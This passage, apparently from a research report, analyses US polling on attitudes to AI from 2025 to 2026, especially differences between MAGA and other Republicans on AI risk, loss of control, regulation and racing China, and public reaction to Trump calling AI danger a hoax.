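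"Concerned" is ambiguous here too. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely but would be disastrous might answer "very concerned", and so might someone who expects one within ten years. Fox didn't ask how likely people thought it was, so 61% isn't necessarily the share of MAGA supporters who expect to lose control to AI.

Polling outside Fox also finds that some people like AI and want protection from it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 people in February and March 2026 whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI. In its *AI Topline* (2026), 43% of those who felt very positive about AI said too little, and 4% said too much. Only 84 people were in that group, so the margin of error on the 43% is about ±11 points, but even the low end, about 32%, is a large minority.

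### Age, schooling, religion and use of AI

MAGA Republicans are older than other Republicans and fewer of them have degrees, and both differences should make them like AI less. In June 2025, 53% of voters under 45 told Fox News that AI was good for society, while 49% of those aged 45 and over said it was bad. In the November poll, graduates were 10 points more likely than other voters to call it good for society. According to YouGov, the share of graduates is 18 points lower among MAGA Republicans than among other Republicans. If education were all that mattered, MAGA Republicans would be about 2 points less positive about AI than other Republicans (18% of 10), but the estimate from the April poll is that they are about 12 points more positive.

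So neither age nor schooling can explain why MAGA supporters like AI, which suggests a political cause, such as loyalty to a president who promotes it. Age and schooling could still explain some of their fear of losing control to it. People in households with incomes under $50,000, where graduates are less common, were 7 points more concerned about losing control than voters overall, and 61% of them did not find AI useful. Fox hasn't reported the control question by schooling or combined income with MAGA support, so it isn't clear whether the 61% is due to poorer MAGA supporters.

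Religion is the most obvious explanation that the published results don't test. Someone who believes God gave humans a special place in creation might find the idea of machines ruling them especially disturbing. Fox recorded respondents' religion in the same poll, but the question it broke down by religion was whether life exists on other planets. Breaking down the control question the same way, separately for MAGA supporters and everyone else, would be a simple test. The April poll shows only that Catholics liked AI more than most, with 52% favourable.

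Voters who like AI tend to use it more. In June 2025, 47% of voters who thought AI was good for society used it at least weekly, while 77% of those who thought it was bad used it rarely or never. People may like AI because they use it or use it because they like it, and a single poll can't separate the two. Frequent use doesn't seem to remove the fear of losing control. Hispanic voters were among the heaviest users in June 2025, when 45% used AI daily or weekly, compared with 27% of all voters, but they were among the most worried about control the following year. These are small groups in two different samples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

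Younger Republicans may differ from older ones. In the poll that asked about control, 61% of Republicans under 45 found AI useful in daily life, and the only other group above 60% was men under 45. If most of the MAGA supporters who like AI are young and most of those who fear losing control to it are older, that would explain much of the contradiction. But each poll included only roughly 275 MAGA supporters, so splitting them at 45 would leave fairly few younger ones, perhaps fewer than the 100 people Fox requires to report a subgroup.

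In January 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 57% of MAGA supporters were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI, compared with 36% of all voters. With Trump in office, that confidence may help explain why they like AI. But it makes their fear of losing control to AI harder to explain, because people who trust the government to regulate AI should worry less about this, and MAGA supporters worried more than voters overall. Either they doubt that regulation can prevent a takeover, or many of them answered the control question by thinking of how bad a takeover would be.

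### Independents as the most negative group

Independents were the most negative group in June 2025, saying AI was bad for society rather than good by 58% to 34%. Democrats were evenly split (46% bad, 44% good), and Republicans leaned towards good (47% to 42%). People who leaned towards a party were counted with that party, which left independents as 18% of the sample, or about 180 people. The 12-point difference between independents and Democrats on "bad" has a margin of error of about ±9 points.

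Marquette found that these voters seldom follow politics closely. They also used AI less than most, with 15% using it daily or weekly. Their dislike of AI is therefore unlikely to come from what either party's leaders say about it, and may come more from unfamiliarity. By June 2026 the share of independents who used AI every day had risen by 13 points, so their views since then should be a fair test of whether using AI makes people approve of it.

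By spring 2026 Democrats had caught up with independents in their negative views of AI. In April, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable opinion, a difference well within chance. In the NBC survey, 56% of Democrats viewed AI negatively, compared with 48% of independents. Independents were still clearly more negative than Republicans in both polls, but the claim that they are the most negative group now depends on the June 2025 result.

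### Worry has grown since 2023, even among Republicans

Fox has asked voters three times how concerned they are about AI technology, in a list of national problems. The share who were extremely or very concerned was 56% in May 2023, 63% in December 2025 and 66% in March 2026. The 2023 figure is less precise than the later ones because Fox asked only half the sample, which gives a margin of error of ±4 points. It is also harder to compare with them because Fox did all its interviews by phone until 2024.

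Fox News found the largest growth from 2023 to December 2025 among liberals and voters under 30 (13 points each), followed by independents (11) and Democrats (10). Pew also found the sharpest increases among liberal Democrats and young people. The figure for independents is the least certain, with a margin of error of about ±14 points, because it compares perhaps 70 people in 2023 with about 140 in 2025.

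Fox gives no figure for Republicans, but if each party's share of respondents was about the same in both polls, the overall rise of 7 points implies a rise of about 3 among Republicans. The margin of error is about ±8 points, so their concern may not have changed. In March 2026 concern was up "across the board", with the biggest increases among women, people without degrees, Democrats and liberals.

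Pew, in contrast, found that Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. Both results can be true, because a Republican who becomes excited about AI while worrying as much as before leaves Pew's "more concerned" category but still counts as concerned in Fox's polls. The Fox trend therefore suggests that many Republicans kept worrying about AI after 2023 but found more to like in it. MAGA supporters show the same combination in the spring polls.

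Voters as a whole have moved in a similar way. When Fox asks for their first reaction to AI without offering a list of answers, the share who say they are afraid or call it dangerous fell from 16% in 2023 to 10% in June 2026, while the share who call it innovative or helpful doubled from 7% to 14%. Over nearly the same period, the share who say they are extremely or very concerned when asked directly rose by 10 points.

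Republicans view AI more favourably than Democrats do, but they are almost as cautious about it. In a December 2025 Fox poll, 8 in 10 voters, including a majority of Republicans, preferred careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In May 2026, Fox asked voters to choose between regulation that protects the public "even if it slows innovation" and regulation that promotes innovation even if it increases risks, and pressed anyone who answered "both" to pick one (Fox News, 2026). Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public. The 6-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is less than half the gap in favourable opinion a month earlier, which was at least 14 points.

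The parties divided more sharply over whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries. Six in ten Democrats wanted it to, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

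## The POLITICO Poll of spring 2026: Trump voters with and without the MAGA label

Fox's published figures for spring 2026 allow only estimates of what non-MAGA Republicans think of AI. The news organisation POLITICO reported results for MAGA and non-MAGA respondents side by side that spring, but it divided people who voted for Trump in 2024, not Republicans. Its pollster, Public First, ran the survey in April. Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) published the survey's first AI results in *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas*. POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* reports the MAGA split and very probably uses the same survey, since both articles report the same question about regulation.

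Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 51% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 42% of MAGA Trump voters. In the non-MAGA group, 43% said the administration had done enough to ensure that the United States leads the world on AI, compared with 55% of the MAGA group. In the non-MAGA group, 54% wanted AI to be safe and well regulated even if that means China develops it faster. The MAGA group split evenly, with 42% putting safety first and 42% wanting to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards.

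On the question about American leadership, non-MAGA Trump voters answered somewhat more like MAGA voters than like people who voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024. Only 26% of Harris voters said the administration had done enough.

The margin of error on these gaps depends on how many Trump voters Public First interviewed. About 77 million people, roughly 29% of American adults, voted for Trump in 2024, so a poll the size of POLITICO's in November 2025 (2,098 adults) would include about 600 of his voters. If 55% of them were MAGA and 38% were not, as in November, the groups would have about 330 and 230 people. The margin on the gap between them would be about ±8 points, or perhaps ±10 after weighting. Voters answer surveys more readily than non-voters, so the actual groups may have been larger and the margin a little smaller.

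By that estimate, the two 12-point gaps are probably real, while the 9-point gap on jobs could be due to chance. The April Fox News poll adds some support, with an implied gap of about 12 points between MAGA and other Republicans in favourable opinion of AI.

### What Trump voters agreed on

Only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide. About three in four wanted it to impose strict regulations or set broad principles for companies to work out. About two thirds of all Americans chose one of those two answers, according to Doherty and colleagues, so Trump voters were no less willing than the public to have the government involved. But the two answers differ a good deal, because a company that writes its own rules under broad principles may face few real limits. POLITICO doesn't report how many Trump voters chose each.

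Dean Ball, who was lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan and has since left the White House, told POLITICO that Republican voters were "not buying" the idea that no regulation is best, but that they didn't want to shut AI down either.

Among Trump voters, 42% said the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, 42% said the risks outweigh the benefits, and 16% didn't know. They were split even though POLITICO found them generally more optimistic about AI than Harris voters. Voters as a whole were also evenly split in March, when Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 of them whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America, and 39% gave each answer. Eight months earlier, 48% had said good and 28% bad.

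A May 2026 poll of about 750 Republican voters suggests even wider support for regulation, though partly because of its wording. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, asked which statement best described how the government should treat risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and 9% chose neither. Both statements describe a government check, so anyone who wanted light rules had to answer "neither". The same poll found 85% in favour of independent audits to verify that advanced AI systems are secure and pose no major national security risk. Few Republicans would object to that aim, and the question mentions no drawbacks.

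### Safety against racing China

POLITICO's question on China states a drawback for each answer. Choosing safety means accepting that China may develop AI faster, and choosing speed means accepting fewer safeguards. Other pollsters word the choice differently.

According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful to rapid development in December 2025, but the question did not mention that the United States might fall behind. In March 2026, Napolitan asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let China take the lead. Of those asked, 43% said limited regulation and 33% said strict rules.

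Polls also differ in how many people they leave undecided, so the last column of the table counts only those who picked a side.

| Poll | Who answered | Safety or regulation | Speed or beating China | Safety, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | about 80% | about 20% | about 80% |
| Napolitan, March 2026 | Registered voters | 43% | 33% | 57% |
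| POLITICO, April 2026 | Non-MAGA Trump voters | 54% | not given | at least 54% |
| POLITICO, April 2026 | MAGA Trump voters | 42% | 42% | 50% |

The drop from 80% to 57% among all voters probably comes more from the wording than from a change in opinion between December and March. Many people who favor caution in general become less sure of it when strict rules might let China take the lead, but most don't change sides. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a poll of 2,702 registered voters that his firm, Change Research, conducted in early April. A majority preferred stricter regulation even though it was described as potentially giving up the American lead.

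Mentioning China also makes the answer depend on how much someone fears a Chinese lead in AI, so two voters who think AI equally dangerous can give opposite answers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans were still more likely than Democrats to call competing with China highly important in the autumn 2026 AP-NORC poll.

Many people may not accept that they have to choose between slowing AI development and staying ahead of China. In September 2026 CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about AI development in general and about China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but people also wanted to slow AI development down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. These views are compatible if people expect the United States to stay ahead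 at a slower pace, or if they imagine China slowing down too. POLITICO's question excludes both possibilities, which may be why 16% of MAGA voters chose neither answer.

At least one in ten Trump voters would accept fewer AI safeguards to beat China but did not choose to have the government stay out. MAGA voters made up 55% of Trump voters, and 42% of them would accept fewer safeguards. That is about 23% of all Trump voters, without counting non-MAGA voters who agreed. Only 13% of Trump voters wanted the government to stay out.

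### Loyalty to Trump or a different sense of danger

The gap between MAGA and other Trump voters might reflect loyalty to Trump's agenda and have little to do with how dangerous people think AI is. His administration wants companies to build AI quickly, with few rules, to stay ahead of China. People tend to adopt the position of a politician they are attached to, responding to what researchers call a leader cue. If MAGA voters are more attached to Trump than his other voters are, and both groups see the same dangers in AI, then MAGA voters may answer differently because they are backing Trump.

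There is strong evidence that MAGA supporters are attached to Trump. Verasight's *Trump still defines MAGA for its supporters* (2026) reports that 92% of 509 MAGA supporters said in April 2026 that he strongly or somewhat represents the movement. In September, 98% of MAGA Republicans and 53% of non-MAGA Republicans approved of his work as president (Fox News, 2026). But many supporters identify only somewhat with the movement. Verasight's *MAGA was never most Americans' movement* (2026) reports that 11% of all adults said in April that they were "strongly" part of it and 14% said "somewhat". Averages for MAGA supporters therefore combine devoted members with a larger number of milder ones, which would weaken any effect of loyalty on the group's answers.

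The administration's position was also clear enough for voters to follow. Trump was pushing to deregulate the AI industry. Swartz reports that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and David Sacks, the former White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, have argued that regulation could make the country lose its technological lead.

It is less certain that MAGA voters took this position because Trump held it. In the Harris poll published in May 2026, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) suggested that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some in his party. But Democrats had no reason to follow Trump, and more than a third of them also grew more positive, so something else, such as using AI more, must account for much of the change. In POLITICO's poll, 42% of MAGA voters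 also went against the administration by putting safety ahead of beating China.

The claim that both groups see the same dangers is the weakest part of the argument. It fits Fox's finding that MAGA supporters fear losing control to AI at least as much as other Republicans do. But MAGA voters were 9 points less likely than other Trump voters to expect a net loss of jobs, on a POLITICO question that didn't mention Trump or China. If that gap is real, MAGA voters see less danger to jobs.

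A defender of the loyalty argument could reply that MAGA voters are more hopeful about the economy overall while Trump is in office. Particle News reports that in POLITICO's November poll, 73% of them expected their own finances to improve over five years, and they were more optimistic than other Trump voters. Their answer about AI and jobs may be part of that optimism. In that case loyalty would cause the gap by changing how much danger people see, and the two explanations would be compatible.

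The size of the gaps is another test of whether MAGA voters answered questions about AI mainly out of loyalty. If they did, the AI gaps should be close to those on questions where loyalty clearly matters. The table below compares the AI gaps with three others. The November poll asked whether respondents trusted Republicans more on the economy. Marquette Law School asked in April 2026 about Trump's use of the military to force change in other countries, and Fox asked about his work as president.

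| Question | MAGA | Non-MAGA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates (POLITICO) | 42% | 51% | 9 |
| Administration has done enough for US leadership in AI (POLITICO) | 55% | 43% | 12 |
| AI safety first, even if China moves faster (POLITICO) | 42% | 54% | 12 |
| Trust Republicans more on the economy (POLITICO, November 2025) | 88% | 63% | 25 |
| Support using the military to force change abroad (Marquette) | 78% | 34% | 44 |
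| Approve of Trump's work as president (Fox News) | 98% | 53% | 45 |

The AI gaps are between a fifth and a half the size of the others. Sampling error can't explain the difference between a 12-point gap and a 44-point one, though different definitions may explain some of it. Marquette's non-MAGA Republicans, who don't view the movement favourably, are probably further from Trump than people who merely don't use the label. But the November question divided Trump voters in the same way as the April questions, and its 25-point gap is still about twice the widest gap on AI.

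If loyalty explains the AI gaps, they should be widest on the question that names the administration and narrowest on the one about jobs. They do fall in roughly that order, but a 3-point difference between gaps is far too small to mean anything in groups of a few hundred people.

Even the question about American leadership is ambiguous. Someone who says the administration hasn't done enough may disapprove of Trump, or may support him and want him to push AI harder. Only 55% of MAGA voters said it had done enough, and nearly all MAGA Republicans approve of Trump, so many of the rest probably weren't criticising him.

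Loyalty probably explains part of the 12-point gaps, since the administration had a known position on both questions. It can't affect views on AI nearly as strongly as it affects views on military action abroad. MAGA voters may also fear China more, which would widen the gap on the safety question even if loyalty had no effect.

### Republican leaders disagreed too

Trump's supporters could find prominent Republicans on both sides of the argument about AI. The longest dispute was over state laws. The White House wanted one light national framework instead of separate state rules, while several Republican politicians defended the states.

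In 2025 Cruz tried to add a ten-year ban on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, blocked the attempt, and the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Blackburn argued that it would upend laws protecting musicians, other creators and children in her state. Until Congress passed a national law, she said, "we can't block states from standing in the gap". So she might have accepted federal rules that replaced state ones, but Cruz's measure included none.

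In late 2025 the White House considered using an executive order to override state AI laws. The Daily Herald reports that a growing number of Republicans feared that AI's rapid growth would weaken the party's populist appeal. They included Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. Some of them wanted rules to protect jobs from automation and teenagers from chatbots, and action on electricity bills driven up by data centres.

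DeSantis then promoted an AI "bill of rights" for Florida that would have placed safeguards on the industry, but it failed. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced an AI safety bill with transparency requirements for the industry. The administration told the state's Republicans that it categorically opposed the bill. Fiefia complained to POLITICO in March 2026 that an "unelected federal bureaucrat" was discouraging states from dealing with their own problems.

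POLITICO reported that some in the MAGA movement blamed Sacks for an approach they saw as too friendly to the big technology companies. Sacks, who came to the White House from venture capital, was its AI czar until early 2026. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, whose podcast has a large MAGA following, was on the other side. By December 2025, Fortune (2025) described him as having all but declared war on AI, just as Trump was preparing to promote it in the election year.

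Bannon's opposition matters for the loyalty argument because he helped to build the movement, so a voter could take his side on AI and feel no less MAGA for it. A MAGA voter might easily ignore DeSantis, who ran against Trump for the presidential nomination in 2024. The even split of MAGA voters between safety and speed could mean that some followed Trump and others followed Bannon, or that most had heard little about the dispute and answered on instinct.

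Campaign spending also came from both sides of the debate over AI regulation. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes a well-funded industry super PAC that presented AI's growth as critical to countering China. By spring 2026, groups favouring regulation were also spending millions of dollars on midterm candidates.

In POLITICO's poll, 59% of Trump voters said the federal government should regulate AI and 24% would leave it to the states, compared with 51% and 27% of Harris voters. Trump voters therefore appeared to agree with the White House about who should make the rules. But people can prefer federal rules without wanting to block state rules while there are no federal ones, and most of those 59% may have shared Blackburn's position. The consumer group Public Citizen, which campaigns for strict regulation, concluded in *Years of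 Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) that voters in both parties reject efforts to stop states from regulating AI.

The answers also depend on the options a poll offers. When Fox gave voters a longer list in December 2025, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. State governments drew about the same share as in the POLITICO poll, but support for the federal government was lower when voters had to choose a specific branch and could pick the industry instead.

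By May 2026 the White House's message was less consistent. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, a press release for Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the White House was considering an executive order to strengthen oversight of AI models. The release presented the group's poll as showing that Republican voters agreed with Trump's own statements on the need for safeguards. So a few weeks after POLITICO's poll, a Republican who wanted strict rules for AI could also claim to be following the president.

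## September 2026: Trump calls AI danger a hoax, and what polls found around it

In September 2026 Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, which made it much harder for his supporters to think he wanted strict rules. Several pollsters interviewed people about AI within days of his posts, so their results allow a rough check on whether his supporters follow his lead on how much to worry about AI.

### Warnings from the industry and Trump's reply

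In the second week of September, researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and accused it of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he also warned that people who build such models say in private that AI could be capable of killing all humans by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk, a Trump donor who runs a rival AI company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea.

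On Sunday 13 September Trump called the demands for regulation "treasonous", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. The next day he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He compared it with the "Global Warming Scam" and blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for it, as The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue* reports. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. He seemed to see this as proof that the warnings were suspect, though it could equally suggest that the leaders were sincere.

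Trump had long opposed AI regulation. Basu (2026) argues in *I am the Hoax Buster* that he had now begun to describe the safety debate in personal and partisan terms, as a conspiracy against America and his own legacy. He put fear of AI in the same category as climate change, on which the parties were already far apart.

His allies explained the backlash somewhat differently. The week before, David Sacks and his *All-In* podcast co-hosts had suggested that it was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. The conservative Townhall column *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) praised Trump for resisting a "moral panic" and accused Musk of wanting rules that would hold back his competitors. Republicans who distrusted the warnings could therefore blame either Democrats or the AI companies for them.

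Other Republicans softened or rejected Trump's claim. On 15 September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the hoax was only the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said it was not a hoax. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried that AI systems might become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who usually side with Trump, also disagreed with him on the record.

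Some Republican donors feared that AI could hurt the party in the midterm elections of 3 November. One told POLITICO that AI may not kill everyone but "might kill vulnerable Republicans this year". Another thought this overblown, arguing that voters cared little about AI beyond data centres and much more about the price of diesel.

On 19 September Trump repeated the hoax claim, said the campaign had begun with an attack on data centres, and promised an "AI Force" and a new AI czar. *Trump says the AI backlash is a Democratic hoax* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with a New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters, in which 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed building data centres to power AI. Opposition was more common among Democrats, but the level among Republicans makes it unlikely that Democrats invented it.

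### What a leader cue should have done

If people form their views of AI danger in response to what political leaders say, Republican worry should have fallen after Trump's posts, most steeply among MAGA supporters, who are the most attached to him. Democratic worry should have risen, because his opponents would react to the same posts by taking the opposite view. Independents should have moved less than either group.

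The timing makes these predictions hard to test. Amodei's essay and the warnings from his staff came out within a week of the posts and probably pushed worry up in both parties. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September in which 69% of adults said they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Republican worry could therefore have risen that week and still ended up lower than it would have been without the posts.

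A growing party gap would be better evidence of a cue from Trump, but it could also mean that Democrats found the industry's warnings more convincing than Republicans did. The warnings and his posts came so close together that no ordinary poll could separate their effects.

Republican voters also heard more than one message about AI. Tillis and Kennedy are Republicans, Musk had given Trump money, and Steve Bannon spoke on 15 September at the same Washington forum on AI as Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that experts and lawmakers at the forum argued for a much stronger response to AI. MAGA supporters who listen to both Bannon and Trump heard contradictory advice in the same week.

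### The polls of 13 to 21 September

*The Economist* and YouGov, among the pollsters that asked about AI in September, had also asked about it in May, which provides a baseline. They interviewed 1,549 adult citizens on 9 to 11 May, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points (YouGov, 2026). In that poll, 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Fewer were pessimistic about its long-term effect on society, at 59% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 46% of Republicans.

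Public First's September survey for POLITICO ran from the day before the posts to the day after. It asked 2,064 adults online how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The conservative outlet Blaze News (2026) reports the answers by 2024 vote. Among Trump voters, 17% said AI would almost certainly do so, 17% saw a significant risk and 27% a moderate one, a total of 61%. Among Harris voters, the figures were 17%, 26% and 29%, a total of 72%.

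Nearly all of this 11-point gap comes from the middle answer, "significant". The same share of Trump and Harris voters thought destruction almost certain. If Public First interviewed about 600 Trump voters and nearly as many Harris voters, the gap's margin of error is about ±7 points after weighting, so Harris voters probably did see more danger.

The two sides differed slightly more over a remedy. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause in the development of more advanced AI and 28% wanted development to continue. Among Trump voters, 44% supported a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, a split about as even as theirs over AI's benefits and risks in April. At least 17% of Trump voters saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity in September but did not favour a pause.

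If Trump and Harris voters made up 29% and 28% of the sample, roughly their shares of all adults, then about a third of the other respondents had no opinion on a pause. Those people probably follow politics less and may never have seen Trump's posts.

Public First also asked about an idea close to Trump's claim. Only 26% of adults thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, according to Landymore. The question was about a stunt by companies, not a plot by Democrats, so a few more people may have agreed with some version of the hoax story.

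The POLITICO survey can't measure the effect of Trump's posts. He posted on the Monday afternoon, after the Sunday interviews were finished, and many people who answered on the Monday or Tuesday had probably not heard of the posts.

Some commentators also read too much into the result. Townhall called the 63% of all adults who saw at least a moderate risk a "sea change in less than a year", because Americans had been about equally divided in December 2025. But that earlier poll, by Navigator Research, asked about data centres, and a person can support those and still think AI might one day destroy humanity. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 76% of voters had already said that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

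Another online survey, taken on 15 and 16 September, polled 1,007 likely voters with a margin of error of ±4 points. Its topline document, *Trump and AI* (2026), doesn't list a sponsor. The method note closely resembles those in *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June poll of likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, and *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of likely voters linked to the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The note may come from a polling firm that both groups hired, in which case the September client could be either of them or someone else. Both groups want tighter limits on AI, so if one of them did commission the poll, its choice of questions deserves some caution.

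| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's work as president | 37% | 4% | 32% | 77% |
| Approve of his handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| Disapprove of his handling of AI policy | 52% | 86% | 50% | 18% |
| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 29% | 10% | 36% | 42% |
| Put safety before innovation | 76% | 80% | 77% | 73% |
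| Put innovation before safety | 12% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 55% | 63% | 60% | 42% |
| Think Trump puts safety first | 13% | 3% | 9% | 28% |

Republicans were far less likely to approve of Trump's AI policy (40%) than of his presidency (77%). They were also slightly less likely to disapprove of it (18%, against 23% for his presidency). Some 42% weren't sure about his AI policy, whereas hardly any were unsure about his presidency. Many Republicans seem to have had no settled view of what he was doing on AI, even in the week of his most emphatic statements about it.

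Supporters can't follow Trump's view on AI if they don't know what it is. Only 42% of Republicans said he put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% didn't know. Since 18% of Republicans put innovation first themselves, at least 24% saw it as Trump's priority but didn't share it.

The question makes safety too easy to choose, because it mentions no downside to safety and doesn't say whether "safety" means preventing extinction or protecting children from chatbots. A Republican could choose it while agreeing with Trump that robots won't take over, and a Democrat could also choose it without fearing extinction. The 73% is therefore weak evidence about fear of extinction, but the answers about Trump's own priority are still informative.

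Republicans were 7 points less likely than Democrats to put safety first. If the party groups were about as large as in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, which had 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, the gap's margin of error is nearly ±10 points, so there may have been no real difference.

In a YouGov poll for CBS News conducted from 16 to 18 September, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. According to CBS, views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". They were more closely tied to expectations about jobs, as people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic on other questions about the technology.

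In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* a few days later, on 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

The same firm thus found a 24-point party gap within a few days of a poll that seemed to find little partisanship. The difference probably comes from how the results were reported, since opinion can't have changed so much over a weekend. *The Economist*'s headline figure counts only people at the top of the scale, while the CBS summary covers all kinds of worry. Many Republicans may have called the risks serious but not "very" serious. Similarly, in Public First's poll, Trump voters were nearly as likely as Harris voters to see a moderate risk (27% against 29%) but less likely to see a significant one.

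### An estimate for MAGA supporters

The headline figures from these polls are for Republicans, or Trump voters, as a whole. But as with Fox's April poll, the figure for all Republicans can be used to estimate how MAGA supporters answered YouGov's question, since they made up 62% of YouGov's Republicans in May.

If the gap between MAGA Republicans and other Republicans was 12 points, as POLITICO found in April on American leadership in AI and on safety, then about 24% of MAGA Republicans and 36% of the others called the risks very serious. If non-MAGA Republicans instead answered exactly like independents, as they roughly do on the economy, the figures would be about 19% and 45%.

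Under either assumption, the MAGA group is the least worried part of the electorate, as it would have to be if its members were taking their cue from Trump. But MAGA Republicans probably already liked AI more than other Republicans did in April, when Fox News asked. To attribute their calm to Trump's posts, a pollster would need to show that the gap between MAGA and other Republicans grew in September. These estimates can't show that, because they assume a gap to begin with.

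### Why the change from May to September proves little

The table below compares the May and September results. Public First compared Harris voters with Trump voters, so the columns don't cover quite the same groups in every row.

| Interviews | Pollster or poll | Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 May | YouGov | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 69% | 68% | +9 |
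| 9–11 May | YouGov | Pessimistic about its long-term effects | 59% | 50% | 46% | +13 |
| 13–15 September | Public First | At least a moderate risk to humanity | 72% | not given | 61% | +11 |
| 13–15 September | Public First | Pause development | 58% | not given | 44% | +14 |
| 15–16 September | *Trump and AI* | Safety before innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% | +7 |
| 18–21 September | YouGov | Risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% | +24 |

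Each row reports a different question, and the questions differ in how extreme an answer must be to count. This may explain why the gap in the last column seems to roughly double after the posts, since the only later row with a gap clearly wider than in May is also the only one that counts just the strongest answer.

Sampling error is a further problem, even when one pollster does both surveys. YouGov's published margin of ±3.5 points is 1.4 times what the formula for a simple random sample gives. Its May poll would have included about 480 Democrats and 510 Republicans, so the margin on the gap between the parties is about ±9 points. The margin on a change in that gap between two such polls is about ±12 points. Even if "pessimistic" and "very serious" measured the same feeling, the gap's growth from 13 to 24 points would be just within that margin.

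Comparing results from different pollsters can mislead, even when they ask nearly the same question. In May, 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast. In the autumn AP-NORC poll, only about half said so, while Democrats stayed at about three quarters, the Los Angeles Times reports. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that Republicans became less worried after Trump told them not to worry.

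The two firms recruit their panels differently, however, which could produce much of the drop. The share of respondents who said AI development was too slow also differed, at 2% in YouGov's poll and 8% in AP-NORC's. That gap could reflect new enthusiasm for AI or just the difference in panels.

AP-NORC also counts people who lean Republican as Republicans and YouGov doesn't, but counting them would probably raise AP-NORC's figure. An 18-point drop is also more than chance would usually produce, so Republican worry could really have fallen. But pollsters have differed by this much without any dramatic event between their polls, as NBC News and Fox did in the spring over how many Republicans viewed AI positively.

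### The same question asked twice

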